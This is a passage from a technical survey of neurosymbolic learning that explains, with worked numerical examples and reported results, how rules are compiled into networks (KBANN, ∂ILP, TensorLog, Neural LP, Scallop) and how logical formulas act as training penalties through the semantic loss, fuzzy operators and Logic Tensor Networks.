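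Sampling was more useful on knowledge bases, where no shortcut was available. Jiao and colleagues tested it on Family, with 19,845 facts about relatives, and on WN18RR, with 86,835 facts about how the meanings of words relate. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. DeepProofLog scored 0.986 on Family and 0.834 on WN18RR. RotatE, a method that uses vectors without rules, scored 0.968 and 0.833. DeepProofLog starts from RotatE's output, so on WN18RR the proofs added almost nothing to accuracy. Semantic-Based Regularization, an undirected system, scored slightly higher there, at 0.840. These results also come from a single run per dataset.

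DeepProofLog's clearer gain was in searching less. On the Family test set, an earlier method that selects which rule instances to generate produced 181,095 for proofs of up to three steps, while DeepProofLog evaluated 12,334. Each of DeepProofLog's positive answers also comes with a proof that a person can check.

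## How are rules compiled forward into the layers of a network?

The systems above start from a question and search backward for proofs. Forward chaining instead runs from facts to conclusions, so an engineer can lay out the rule applications as layers of a neural network before anyone asks a question. The facts enter at the first layer, each later layer derives more atoms from the one before, and the last layer holds the answer.

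### Rules as neurons

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, an early system that converts a set of rules into a network that gives the same answers, then trains that network on examples. To build the network, KBANN first arranges the rules as a tree. An "or" node joins the alternative rules for a conclusion, and an "and" node joins the conditions of one rule. Each node then becomes a neuron, with the facts as the network's inputs and the final conclusion as its output.

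A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, subtracts a number called the bias, and passes the total x through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The output is close to 1 if x is well above 0, and close to 0 if x is well below 0. KBANN derives all the weights and biases from one number ω, which Towell and Shavlik usually set to 4:

- An "and" neuron has weight ω for each ordinary condition, weight −ω for each negated condition, and bias (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of ordinary conditions.
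- An "or" neuron has weight ω for each alternative and bias ω/2.

In the alarm program, Mary calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it. This rule becomes an "and" neuron with two weights of 4 and a bias of 1.5 × 4 = 6. The alarm is an "or" neuron whose inputs are burglary and earthquake, with two weights of 4 and a bias of 2.

| Inputs that are true | "And" neuron: total | Output | "Or" neuron: total | Output |
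|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0.998 |
| One | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.002 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |

The outputs only approximate true and false, and the approximation gets worse with each layer. If there is a burglary and Mary can hear the alarm, the alarm neuron outputs 0.88, and the neuron for Mary's call outputs 0.82. With no burglary or earthquake, the call neuron outputs 0.18.

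If a conclusion has several rules with more than one condition each, every rule needs its own neuron. Towell and Shavlik give the example of one rule with conditions 1 to 3 and another with conditions 4 to 7. A single neuron only adds up its inputs, so any bias low enough for conditions 1 to 3 to activate it would also let it be activated by a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7, which satisfies neither rule.

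At this point the network can only reproduce the rules. KBANN therefore adds inputs for features that don't appear in the rules, and extra hidden neurons if the user asks for them. It also adds links with weight zero between neighbouring layers and shifts all weights slightly at random. Training can then revise the rules by raising a weight from zero, which adds a condition to a rule, or by lowering one of the original weights, which removes a condition. Because the network's initial outputs are confident even when the rules are wrong, Towell and Shavlik trained it with cross-entropy, which corrects confident mistakes faster than squared error, the standard loss at the time.

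One test of KBANN used 53 promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes, and 53 other sequences, with 14 rules taken from the biological literature. On their own, the rules identified none of the promoters, but they gave the network a useful start. With about 15 training examples, KBANN's error rate was within five percentage points of its level with 80 examples, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 examples to get that close to its own final level. On a larger DNA dataset with sparser rules, KBANN was also more accurate when examples were few, but the ordinary network ended up about two percentage points more accurate.

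Takemura and Inoue (2026) compile rules in a similar way in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, using one matrix to record the conditions of each rule and another to record its conclusion. They replace the logistic function with sums capped at 1, which makes "and" the Łukasiewicz t-norm. True inputs then give exactly 1 instead of 0.88. The matrices stay fixed, so training changes only the network that supplies the atoms' degrees of truth.

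KBANN does not allow variables or recursion, where a conclusion depends on itself. Towell and Shavlik banned recursion to keep training simple and did not consider the ban fundamental. The lack of variables is harder to work around. An engineer could ground the rules first, but each ground copy would then have its own weights, and what the network learned about John and Mary would not carry over to anyone else. Lifted Relational Neural Networks solve this by attaching each weight to a rule with variables, so that all ground copies of the rule share the weight. Each set of facts produces a network of a different shape with the same weights. According to De Raedt and colleagues, each neuron's output can be interpreted as an atom's degree of truth.

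### Learning which rules to apply

KBANN needs rules to start from. Inductive logic programming tries to find the rules from background facts and examples of atoms that should be true or false. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduced differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), a system that does this search by gradient descent.

∂ILP keeps a vector with one truth degree for every ground atom. Background facts start at 1 and all other atoms at 0. A template generates the candidate rules. Each rule has two conditions (which may be the same condition twice) and contains no constants, and a pair of rules defines each predicate. Every possible pair has a weight, and a softmax makes the weights add up to 1. One step of forward chaining works as follows:

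1. For each rule and each atom it could derive, ∂ILP multiplies the degrees of the two conditions. If several choices of objects derive the same atom, it keeps the largest product.
2. For each pair of rules, it takes the larger of the two results.
3. It averages the results of all pairs, using the softmax weights.
4. It combines this average y with the atom's previous degree x, giving x + y − x·y.

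The number of steps is fixed in advance, and each step is a layer of the network.

Suppose Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cy's parent, and the system has to learn what "ancestor" means. To keep the example small, let there be only two candidate pairs. Both contain the rule ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y). The correct pair adds

ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ ancestor(Z, Y),

and the wrong pair adds ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(Y, X), which makes children the ancestors of their parents. Say that the correct pair currently has weight 0.6 and the wrong pair 0.4.

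| Atom | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ancestor(ann, bob) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ancestor(bob, cy) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ancestor(ann, cy) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| ancestor(bob, ann) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| ancestor(ann, ann) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the first step, both pairs derive that parents are ancestors, so those atoms get degree 1. Only the wrong pair derives ancestor(bob, ann), which gets degree 0.4. In the second step, the correct pair uses ancestor(bob, cy) to derive ancestor(ann, cy) with degree 0.6. The wrong pair derives ancestor(bob, ann) again, and its degree rises to 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64. Because Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is supposedly Ann's ancestor, the correct recursive rule also derives that Ann is her own ancestor, with degree 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

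Training compares these degrees with the examples' labels. If w is the weight of the correct pair, ancestor(ann, cy) has degree w after two steps and ancestor(bob, ann) has degree 1 − w². With the first atom labelled true and the second false, the total loss is −ln w − ln w² = −3 ln w, which is 1.53 at w = 0.6. Gradient descent lowers this loss by raising w. At w = 0.9, the degrees are 0.9 and 0.19, and the loss is 0.32.

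Two steps are enough to reach a grandchild, but with these rules a great-grandchild requires a third. The limit on steps applies only to the compiled network. Once a pair of rules has been learned, a person can extract them and run them as an ordinary logic program for as many steps as necessary.

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small problems. In one, the system had to find which points of a graph lie on a cycle. It invented a helper predicate with the rules pred(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y) and pred(X, Y) ← pred(X, Z) ∧ pred(Z, Y), which define "ancestor" if edge means parent. All 200 training runs solved this problem. The system was much less reliable on other problems, and only 10% of runs learned which numbers are divisible by three. The successful runs used only the numbers 0 to 6 but produced rules that hold for numbers of any size. Evans and Grefenstette recommend training many times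 and keeping the run with the lowest training loss, which works here because the system can only express general rules and can't memorise the examples.

∂ILP learned "grandparent" in 96.5% of runs with the product t-norm, 61% with the Gödel t-norm and none with the Łukasiewicz t-norm. The Łukasiewicz "and" gives no gradient when the two truth degrees add up to less than 1, which is common early in training. ∂ILP also tolerated some wrong labels, whereas a classical system that demands a perfect fit fails after a single one. With 10% of the labels flipped, ∂ILP's mean squared error on test data stayed at 0.005 or below on five of six problems.

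In another experiment, an image classifier supplied the starting degrees, and ∂ILP learned "less than" from pairs of handwritten digits. It still did well when training left out 70% of the possible digit pairs. But the classifier had already been trained on labelled digits, so the experiment did not test whether a system can learn rules and perception together.

The main drawback of ∂ILP is its memory use, since it stores a degree for every ground atom and a weight for every pair of candidate rules. This restricted it to predicates with at most two arguments and to small sets of facts. It also needs either a suitable template supplied by a person or a search over templates. *ANDRE* (2026) removes the template. For each predicate that could appear in a rule, the system learns whether to include it, negate it or leave it out, and extra loss terms push these soft choices toward a valid rule.

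### Relations as matrices

For some rules, a network can do forward chaining with nothing but matrix multiplication. Cohen (2016), in *TensorLog*, represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every object. The entry in row a and column b is the weight of the fact that relates a to b, or 0 if there is no such fact. Take the rule

hasUncle(X, Y) ← hasParent(X, W) ∧ hasBrother(W, Y).

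It is a chain, because each condition starts from the object where the previous one ended. Suppose there are three people, Joe, Sue and Tom. Joe has Sue as a parent with weight 0.9, and Sue has Tom as a brother with weight 0.8. In that order, the matrices are:

| hasParent | Joe | Sue | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joe** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Sue** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tom** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| hasBrother | Joe | Sue | Tom |
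|---|---|---|---|
| **Joe** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sue** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Tom** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find Joe's uncles, TensorLog starts with the vector (1, 0, 0), which stands for Joe. Multiplying it by the first matrix gives (0, 0.9, 0), Joe's parents. Multiplying that by the second matrix gives (0, 0, 0.72), so Tom is Joe's uncle with score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. TensorLog doesn't have to ground the rule for everyone in the database, because the vector only holds the objects reached from Joe. A recursive rule repeats its multiplications up to a fixed depth.

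TensorLog adds the scores of rules that have the same conclusion. If a second rule, through the husband of an aunt, also makes Tom an uncle, with score 0.5, the sum is 1.22, which can't be a probability. If the facts behind the two rules are independent, the correct value is 1 − 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86. DeepProbLog avoids this double counting by compiling a circuit. Cohen accepted it for speed, and TensorLog rescales the scores so that all the answers to a question add up to 1. The rescaled scores can rank Joe's possible uncles, but they don't give the probability that Tom is one of them. On a path-finding problem in a 16-by-16 grid, TensorLog took 5.2 milliseconds, and ProbLog's exact method took 100 to 120 seconds.

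TensorLog learns weights for facts and rules but needs the rules in advance. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural LP, which learns the chains as well. At each step it multiplies by a weighted mixture of all the relation matrices, and a recurrent network chooses the weights for each type of question. In the example, the first step might put 0.7 on hasParent and 0.3 on hasBrother, and the second step 0.2 and 0.8. The product of the two mixtures covers all four chains of length two at once:

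| First relation | Second relation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| hasParent | hasBrother | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| hasBrother | hasBrother | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| hasParent | hasParent | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| hasBrother | hasParent | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

Neural LP can therefore learn rules without listing them, and people can recover the rules by multiplying the weights. One rule it learned estimates where someone married from the places within their country of nationality. Further weights let it mix chains of different lengths. But it can't weight each chain independently. With only two steps, any setting that favours both "parent, then brother" and "brother, then parent" also gives some confidence to "parent, then parent" and "brother, then brother".

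The rules mention no particular entity, so they also work for entities that were absent from training. Yang and colleagues tested this by training and testing on separate sets of entities. On WN18, a collection of facts about word meanings, Neural LP ranked the right answer in its top ten 94.5% of the time. TransE, which learns a vector for each entity, scored 0.01%, as expected, since the vectors for the test entities had no training. WN18 is an easy test for rules because many of its relations have an inverse that reveals the answer. On a harder dataset without such pairs, Neural LP scored 28.0% and TransE 0.5%.

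Neural Logic Machines are not limited to chains. They store each predicate as an array with an entry for every combination of objects. Small neural networks, shared across all combinations, compute the next array from the previous one. These networks replace written rules, so they can learn more complicated conditions, but it is harder to read a rule out of them.

### Forward evaluation with tags

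*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) keeps the rules as a program instead of turning them into fixed layers. Its language is based on Datalog, a relative of Prolog for querying databases, and supports recursion, negation and operations such as counting. The system applies the rules forward, and each fact has a tag with information about how it was derived. An operation written ⊗ combines the tags of a rule's conditions, and another, written ⊕, merges the tags when a fact has several derivations. A programmer can change what the system computes by choosing different tags, without changing the rules.

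In the simplest version with numerical tags, ⊗ is the minimum and ⊕ is the maximum (the Gödel "and" and "or"). With burglary at 0.6 and earthquake at 0.3, the alarm gets the tag 0.6 instead of the 0.72 calculated earlier for independent events.

Tags also change when forward chaining can stop. Ordinary Datalog stops when no new facts appear, but in Scallop a known fact can still get a better tag. Li and colleagues show this with a small maze in which a neural network estimates where the enemies are. Scallop first finds a path to the goal that probably runs into an enemy, so the tag is only 0.1. Longer paths raise the tag to 0.2 and then, in the sixth round, to 0.9, whereas ordinary Datalog would have stopped after four rounds.

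A more informative tag records each derivation as a set of input facts. The alarm's tag is then {burglary} or {earthquake}, and the system can use it to compute the correct probability, 0.72. But the number of derivations can grow exponentially, for example when a maze has many possible paths. Scallop therefore offers tags that keep only the k most probable derivations, with k = 1 by default.

With k = 1, Scallop keeps only {burglary} for the alarm, so the alarm's probability drops to 0.6. The error can grow in later steps, because the best derivation of an intermediate fact is not always part of the best derivation of the final answer. Suppose a building must be evacuated if the alarm sounds and there is an earthquake. An earthquake always sets off the alarm, so the correct probability of an evacuation is 0.3. But Scallop has already discarded the derivation of the alarm from the earthquake,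 so it combines {burglary} with {earthquake} and gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

Keeping only one derivation also affects training, because discarded derivations get no gradient. In digit addition, exact inference spreads the credit for a sum of 9 over all ten possible pairs of digits. With k = 1, the most probable pair gets all the credit, even if it is wrong and an untrained network gives it only a slightly higher probability than the others. Sums of 0 and 18 can still correct such mistakes, because each has only one possible pair. A larger k keeps more alternatives but requires more computation.

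Li and colleagues nevertheless report that k = 1 works best for many applications. In one of them, an agent moves through a 5-by-5 maze and gets a reward only if it reaches the goal without meeting an enemy. A network identifies what is in each cell, and a Scallop program looks for a safe path. After 50 training games, this agent succeeded in 99.4% of tests, whereas a network that chose moves directly from the image reached 84.9% after 50,000 games. Most of this advantage comes from the program, which already specifies how to find a path, so the network only has to learn to recognise what is in each cell.

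## How does logic act as a penalty during training?

In the systems described so far, rules calculate the answer. A logical penalty leaves the answer to the network and changes only what the network learns. At each training step, the program adds the penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × logical penalty.

The ordinary loss compares the outputs with labels. The designer picks the weight w, which sets how much the formula counts relative to the labels. If w is too small, the formula has little effect, and if it is too large, the network may satisfy the formula but fit the labels poorly. The network's architecture doesn't have to change, because gradient descent can minimize the sum like any other loss.

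### A penalty based on probabilities

The alarm example used the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues, which is easiest to derive for a classifier. Suppose a network sorts images into cats, dogs and horses, and for one image it outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula is "exactly one of the three classes is true". If each output is the probability of an independent atom, there are eight possible worlds, and three of them satisfy the formula:

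| The only true atom | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| dog | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| horse | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |

Their sum, 0.582, is the weighted model count, the same quantity that gives the probability of a query in DeepProbLog. The semantic loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.54. (Dividing the three probabilities by their sum would give a corrected prediction, but the penalty uses only the sum.)

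The logarithm puts formulas and labels on the same scale. The label "cat" is equivalent to a formula with a single atom, whose weighted model count is 0.7, and the usual cross-entropy loss for that label is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Xu and colleagues require that a one-atom formula have the same penalty as a label, that outputs satisfying a formula with certainty have no penalty, and that a stricter formula never have a smaller penalty than a looser one. With some further technical requirements, they prove that only the semantic loss meets them all, up to a constant factor. Logically equivalent formulas therefore always have the same penalty, however they are written.

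If the image has the label "cat" and w is 0.5, the total loss is 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.63. If it has no label, the first term disappears and the loss is 0.27.

### Why the penalty needs no labels

As in the alarm example, the penalty depends only on the outputs and the formula, so it has a gradient even without a label. Here its rate of change is −0.79 for cat, +0.67 for dog and +0.65 for horse, so gradient descent raises the first output and lowers the other two. The more firmly the network settles on one class, the lower the penalty:

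| Outputs | Weighted model count | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.81 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.582 | 0.54 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.04 |

The outputs in each row add up to 1 because they come from a softmax, but the semantic loss treats them as independent, so it still penalises a row that spreads probability over several classes. Giving 98% to the wrong class would incur the same low penalty as giving 98% to the right one, so training still needs some labels. With those labels in place, the penalty also pushes the network to put most of the probability on one class for each unlabelled image, which moves the boundaries between classes away from those images.

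Adding the semantic loss raised an ordinary network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 78.5% to 98.4% when 100 training images were labelled and the rest were unlabelled. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, accuracy with 100 labels rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. With all labels available, the semantic loss made no real difference on either dataset, because the network already satisfied the formula on almost every training image.

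Most of the gain on digits came from training the network to concentrate its predictions on one digit, which does not require logic. Xu and colleagues also tried an entropy penalty, an older technique that discourages spread-out predictions, and it reached 96.3% accuracy with 100 labels. The semantic loss has the advantage of also working for complicated formulas, which have no obvious entropy penalty.

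### Truth degrees and "for all"

Semantic-Based Regularization and Logic Tensor Networks build their penalties from fuzzy logic. A learned function outputs each atom's truth degree, and training adjusts this function to bring the truth degree of the whole formula close to 1.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) applies the formula "every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest" to an image with two objects. The network gives the first object a degree of 0.9 for being a chair. It gives the second 0.95 for being part of the first, 0.5 for being a cushion and 0.1 for being an armrest. With product connectives, the formula has a truth degree of 0.61. The strongest push, 0.77, raises "the second object is a cushion", which is the more plausible way to satisfy the formula, while the push on "armrest" is 0.43. But the penalty also pushes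 "the first object is a chair" down by 0.43, because a formula about chairs holds trivially if there is no chair.

A formula that starts with "for all" has one truth degree for each object or pair of objects, and the system has to combine them into a single number. Semantic-Based Regularization, which its designers developed for kernel machines (classifiers that compare new examples with stored ones), takes the average. Logic Tensor Networks use an adjustable version of the average. For truth degrees a₁, …, aₙ, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, define the truth degree of "for all" as

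1 − ( ((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

Each 1 − a is the distance of one instance from complete truth. The exponent p controls how strict "for all" is. Suppose the formula is "all ravens are black", and its degrees for three objects are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3:

| Version of "for all" | Truth degree |
|---|---|
| p = 1 (the average) | 0.70 |
| p = 2 | 0.59 |
| p = 6 | 0.42 |
| Minimum (the limit for very large p) | 0.30 |

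A low p tolerates exceptions, so it suits rules of thumb, and a designer can choose a different p for each formula. "There exists" has a similar definition that approaches the maximum instead of the minimum as p increases. But at p = 1 both are the plain average, so "all ravens are black" and "some raven is black" get the same value.

Logic Tensor Networks also represent labels as formulas. In a two-class task, one formula states that the classifier A is true for all positive examples, and another that it is false for all negative ones. The loss is 1 minus the combined truth degree of all formulas, so labels and background knowledge enter the loss in the same form. In practice, each training step evaluates "for all" only on a small batch of examples, so the truth degree varies from batch to batch.

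Unlike the semantic loss, a fuzzy penalty can differ between logically equivalent formulas. Take "exactly one class" again, with Łukasiewicz connectives and outputs of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. Suppose we write it as "at least one class is true, and no two are true together". "At least one" has degree min(1, 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1. "Cat and dog" has degree max(0, 0.7 + 0.2 − 1) = 0, as do the other pairs, so the whole formula has degree 1 and there is no penalty. The same happens for any outputs that add up to 1. An equivalent formula is "only cat, or only dog, or only horse". "Only cat" has degree 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.4 and the other two cases have degree 0, so this formula has degree 0.4. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tried two versions of a fuzzy penalty as a comparison. One version always had a truth degree of 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it,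 so the network learned nothing from either.

### Penalties for numerical inequalities

Some knowledge concerns numbers, for example that a train can't arrive before it departs. DL2, a system Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns such comparisons directly into penalties. For the constraint t ≤ u, the penalty is max(0, t − u), the amount by which t exceeds u. If a train departs at 14.0 hours and the network predicts arrival at 13.5, the penalty is 0.5. Its gradient pushes the predicted arrival later at a constant rate until it reaches 14.0, where the penalty and its gradient are both 0.

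DL2 adds penalties for "and" and multiplies them for "or". If one inequality fails by 2 and another by 0.5, their "and" has a penalty of 2.5 and their "or" a penalty of 1. The sum is 0 only if both inequalities hold, while the product is 0 if at least one does. DL2 has no separate operation for "not", so it rewrites "not t ≤ u" as "u < t". Marra and colleagues list DL2 among the fuzzy systems, although its penalties measure violation on a scale with no upper limit instead of truth between 0 and 1. A drawback of this scale is that it depends on the units. An error of half an hour can have a penalty of 0.5 in hours or 30 in minutes, so the designer has to adjust the weight to match.

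### When the gradient disappears

Training depends on the penalty's gradient, so the network may learn nothing from a penalty that measures violations correctly. Van Krieken and colleagues analysed the gradients of the common fuzzy operators and found many of them unsuitable for training.

Suppose "all ravens are black" has a truth degree of 0.9 for nine objects and 0.3 for a tenth. The table shows how strongly each version of "for all" pushes these degrees up:

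| Version of "for all" | Truth degree | Push on the 0.3 | Push on each 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gödel (minimum) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Logarithm of the product | (−2.15) | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Logic Tensor Networks, p = 2 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The Łukasiewicz version has no gradient unless the average degree is above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten objects. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that only 1/n! of all possible inputs meet this condition, or about one in 3.6 million when n is 10.

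The minimum always has a gradient, but only for the object with the lowest degree. If that object is an exception, such as a raven painted red, the whole gradient points in the wrong direction. The product gives every object a gradient, but these gradients shrink as the number of objects grows. If all ten degrees were 0.5, the gradient for each would be 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

Taking the logarithm of the product solves this problem. The gradient for a truth degree a is then 1/a, whatever the other degrees are, so if ten degrees are all 0.5, each has a gradient of 2. The result has the same form as cross-entropy. This method works only when "for all" is at the front of the formula, because the logarithm is not a truth degree and other connectives can't take it as input.

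Van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on images of handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images. Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy. They added formulas about pairs of images, such as "if both images are zeros, they show the same digit", and compared versions of "for all" while keeping the other operators fixed. Accuracy rose to 96.3% with the logarithm of the product and 96.2% with the Logic Tensor Networks version with p = 2, but fell to 86.6% with the minimum and 78.2% with the Łukasiewicz version. Adding correct formulas can therefore reduce accuracy if the operator is poorly chosen.

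An operator that fails in one role can do well in another. On a related problem about pairs of digits that add up to 9, Łukasiewicz connectives for "and" and "or" reached 97.0%, probably because they combined far fewer values and the gradient rarely vanished. Product connectives in the same role reached only 20.3%. Yet the product was the only t-norm that worked well in every role at once. The best results came from mixing operators of different t-norms, but such a mixture no longer satisfies the usual laws of logic.

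Even the product a·b has a zero gradient when both values are exactly 0, and the gradient formula for the Logic Tensor Networks "for all" divides by zero when every instance is completely true. Badreddine and colleagues avoid both cases by shifting the inputs slightly before applying the operator, so a 0 might become 0.0001 and a 1 might become 0.9999.

### When the network makes the condition false

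An implication like "if it is a raven, it is black" is true whenever its condition is false. A network shown a white raven can therefore satisfy it by classifying the bird as black or as not a raven. How strongly training pushes the network toward each answer depends on the fuzzy implication. The table compares four common choices, where a is the truth degree of "raven" and c that of "black". The last column gives the accuracy on the digit problem when van Krieken and colleagues changed only the implication.

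| Implication | Truth degree | Push on raven and black at a = 0.6, c = 0.5 | Push on raven and black at a = 0.1, c = 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + a·c | −0.5, +0.6 | −1, +0.1 | 96.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + c) | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 96.0% |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | −1.39, +1.67 | 0, +10 | 93.6% |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 90.5% |

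The Reichenbach implication, which is "not a, or c" with product connectives, has the most sensible gradients. It raises "black" in proportion to how likely the object is to be a raven. Still, if training starts at 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black and continues until the implication is completely true, it can end at 0.3 for raven and 1 for black. The prediction has then changed from probably a raven to probably some other black object.

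Removing the push on the condition, as the Gödel implication does, made accuracy much worse. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz implications push "black" up equally and differ only in whether they also push "raven" down, yet their accuracy differs by 5.5 percentage points. Lowering the condition is usually the right correction because most objects are neither ravens nor black. In the digit problem, for example, two random images are both zeros only about once in a hundred pairs. The Goguen implication handles such cases especially badly, because its push to make an object black is strongest when the object is almost certainly not a raven, for example with a degree of 0.1.

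The Gödel and Goguen implications also give no gradient when a ≤ c, which covers half of all inputs. If the network outputs 0.499 for raven and 0.5 for black, it is almost completely uncertain about both, but the formula counts as completely true. The same holds for the Łukasiewicz implication. All three belong to the family of implications that Semantic-Based Regularization uses.

The Reichenbach implication has a different imbalance, because it strongly pushes objects that are clearly neither ravens nor black, even though they already satisfy the formula almost completely. When both atoms have a truth degree of 0.05, the push on "raven" is −0.95, compared with −0.5 in the uncertain case of 0.6 and 0.5. Since there are so many of these objects, they can dominate training. Van Krieken and colleagues propose passing the implication's truth degree through an S-shaped curve, which is steep in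 the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1. With the steepness they used in most experiments, the push at 0.05 shrinks to about −0.14, while the push in the uncertain case is about −0.56. With the optimiser Adam, this sigmoidal implication did no better than the original, at 96.3% accuracy, but it reached 97.3% with plain gradient descent. Using the formulas for both digit problems together raised accuracy to 98.0%.

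Logic Tensor Networks offer another remedy when the condition is already known. A guarded quantifier evaluates the conclusion only for objects that meet the condition. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects, of which only the last two meet the condition. The conclusion is true to degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. With an ordinary implication and a plain average, the implication counts as completely true for the first object, and the result is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83. The guarded version leaves that object out and gives (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. Because the condition is a fixed test with no gradient, training can't satisfy the formula by making the condition false, but the network also can't learn anything about the condition from the formula.

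### What remains after training

Once training ends, the program discards the formula. A Logic Tensor Network then makes a prediction by running the input through the neural network, just like a network trained without a penalty. This keeps prediction fast, but nothing checks the output against the formula, so the network satisfies the formula only as far as it has learned to.

Xu and colleagues measured how far that is on two tasks with difficult constraints. In one, a network had to find the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid by predicting whether each link was on it, and the formula required the chosen links to form a path between the specified endpoints. In the other, a network predicted how a person would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the formula required the output to be a valid ranking.

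| Task and training | Outputs that satisfy the formula | Outputs that are entirely correct | Single yes/no answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, labels only | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Rankings, labels only | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

The penalty made valid outputs ten times as common for paths and twenty times as common for rankings, but three in ten predicted paths and almost half of the predicted rankings were still invalid. The penalty also slightly lowered the accuracy of individual answers, because the network now had to make them fit together.

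Checking that a trained network makes a statement true also doesn't establish that the statement follows from the formulas, because a different network might satisfy the same formulas and make the statement false. Badreddine and colleagues therefore suggest searching for a counterexample. They use gradient descent to look for network weights that keep the formulas above a chosen truth degree while making the statement as false as possible. If the search fails, they assume that the statement follows. This is weaker than a proof, because gradient descent can miss a counterexample.

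### Penalties for rules about time

Recent work applies fuzzy formulas to sequences of events. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses them for business processes such as loan applications. A neural network represents the predicate "approved", and the formulas use the adjustable "for all" described above. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) studies formulas in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

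One of their examples is a factory with the rule "do not package until inspection has been completed". The network sees a sequence of images and has to learn which activity each one shows. The only label records whether the whole sequence obeys the rule, so this is distant supervision, and the loss compares that label with the formula's truth degree. Suppose the network gives three images these degrees:

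| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Packaging | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

"No packaging until inspection" holds if some image shows an inspection and no earlier image shows packaging. Under Gödel logic, the second image makes this true to degree min(0.7, 1 − 0.1) = 0.7. The third gives min(0.6, 0.9, 0.8) = 0.6 and the first gives 0.1, so the formula's overall degree of truth is the maximum, 0.7. If the second image really shows packaging, the label records a violation, and the gradient step lowers the 0.7 that the network wrongly gave to "inspecting" for that image.

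Earlier systems mostly translated the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the sequence. Building and running one takes a lot of computation when the rules are complicated. Andreoni and colleagues evaluate the formula directly, as in the example. They found that this scales much better than a leading probabilistic method based on automata and predicts about as well, sometimes better. The choice of fuzzy logic again had a large effect on accuracy. It also affected what the formulas meant. Only Gödel logic preserved all the usual equivalences between temporal operators, so some operators needed their own definitions under product and Łukasiewicz logic.

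## How can constraints still act when the network makes a prediction?

A network trained with a logical penalty can still make predictions that violate the formula. To avoid this, a system can keep the formula and apply it to every prediction. Markov logic and its neural extensions make outputs that violate the formula less probable, while constraint layers rule them out.

### Markov logic

Markov logic gives each formula i a weight wᵢ and each possible world ω the probability

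p(ω) = exp(w₁n₁(ω) + … + wₘnₘ(ω)) / Z.

Here nᵢ(ω) is the number of ground instances of formula i that are true in ω. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible worlds, so the probabilities add up to 1.

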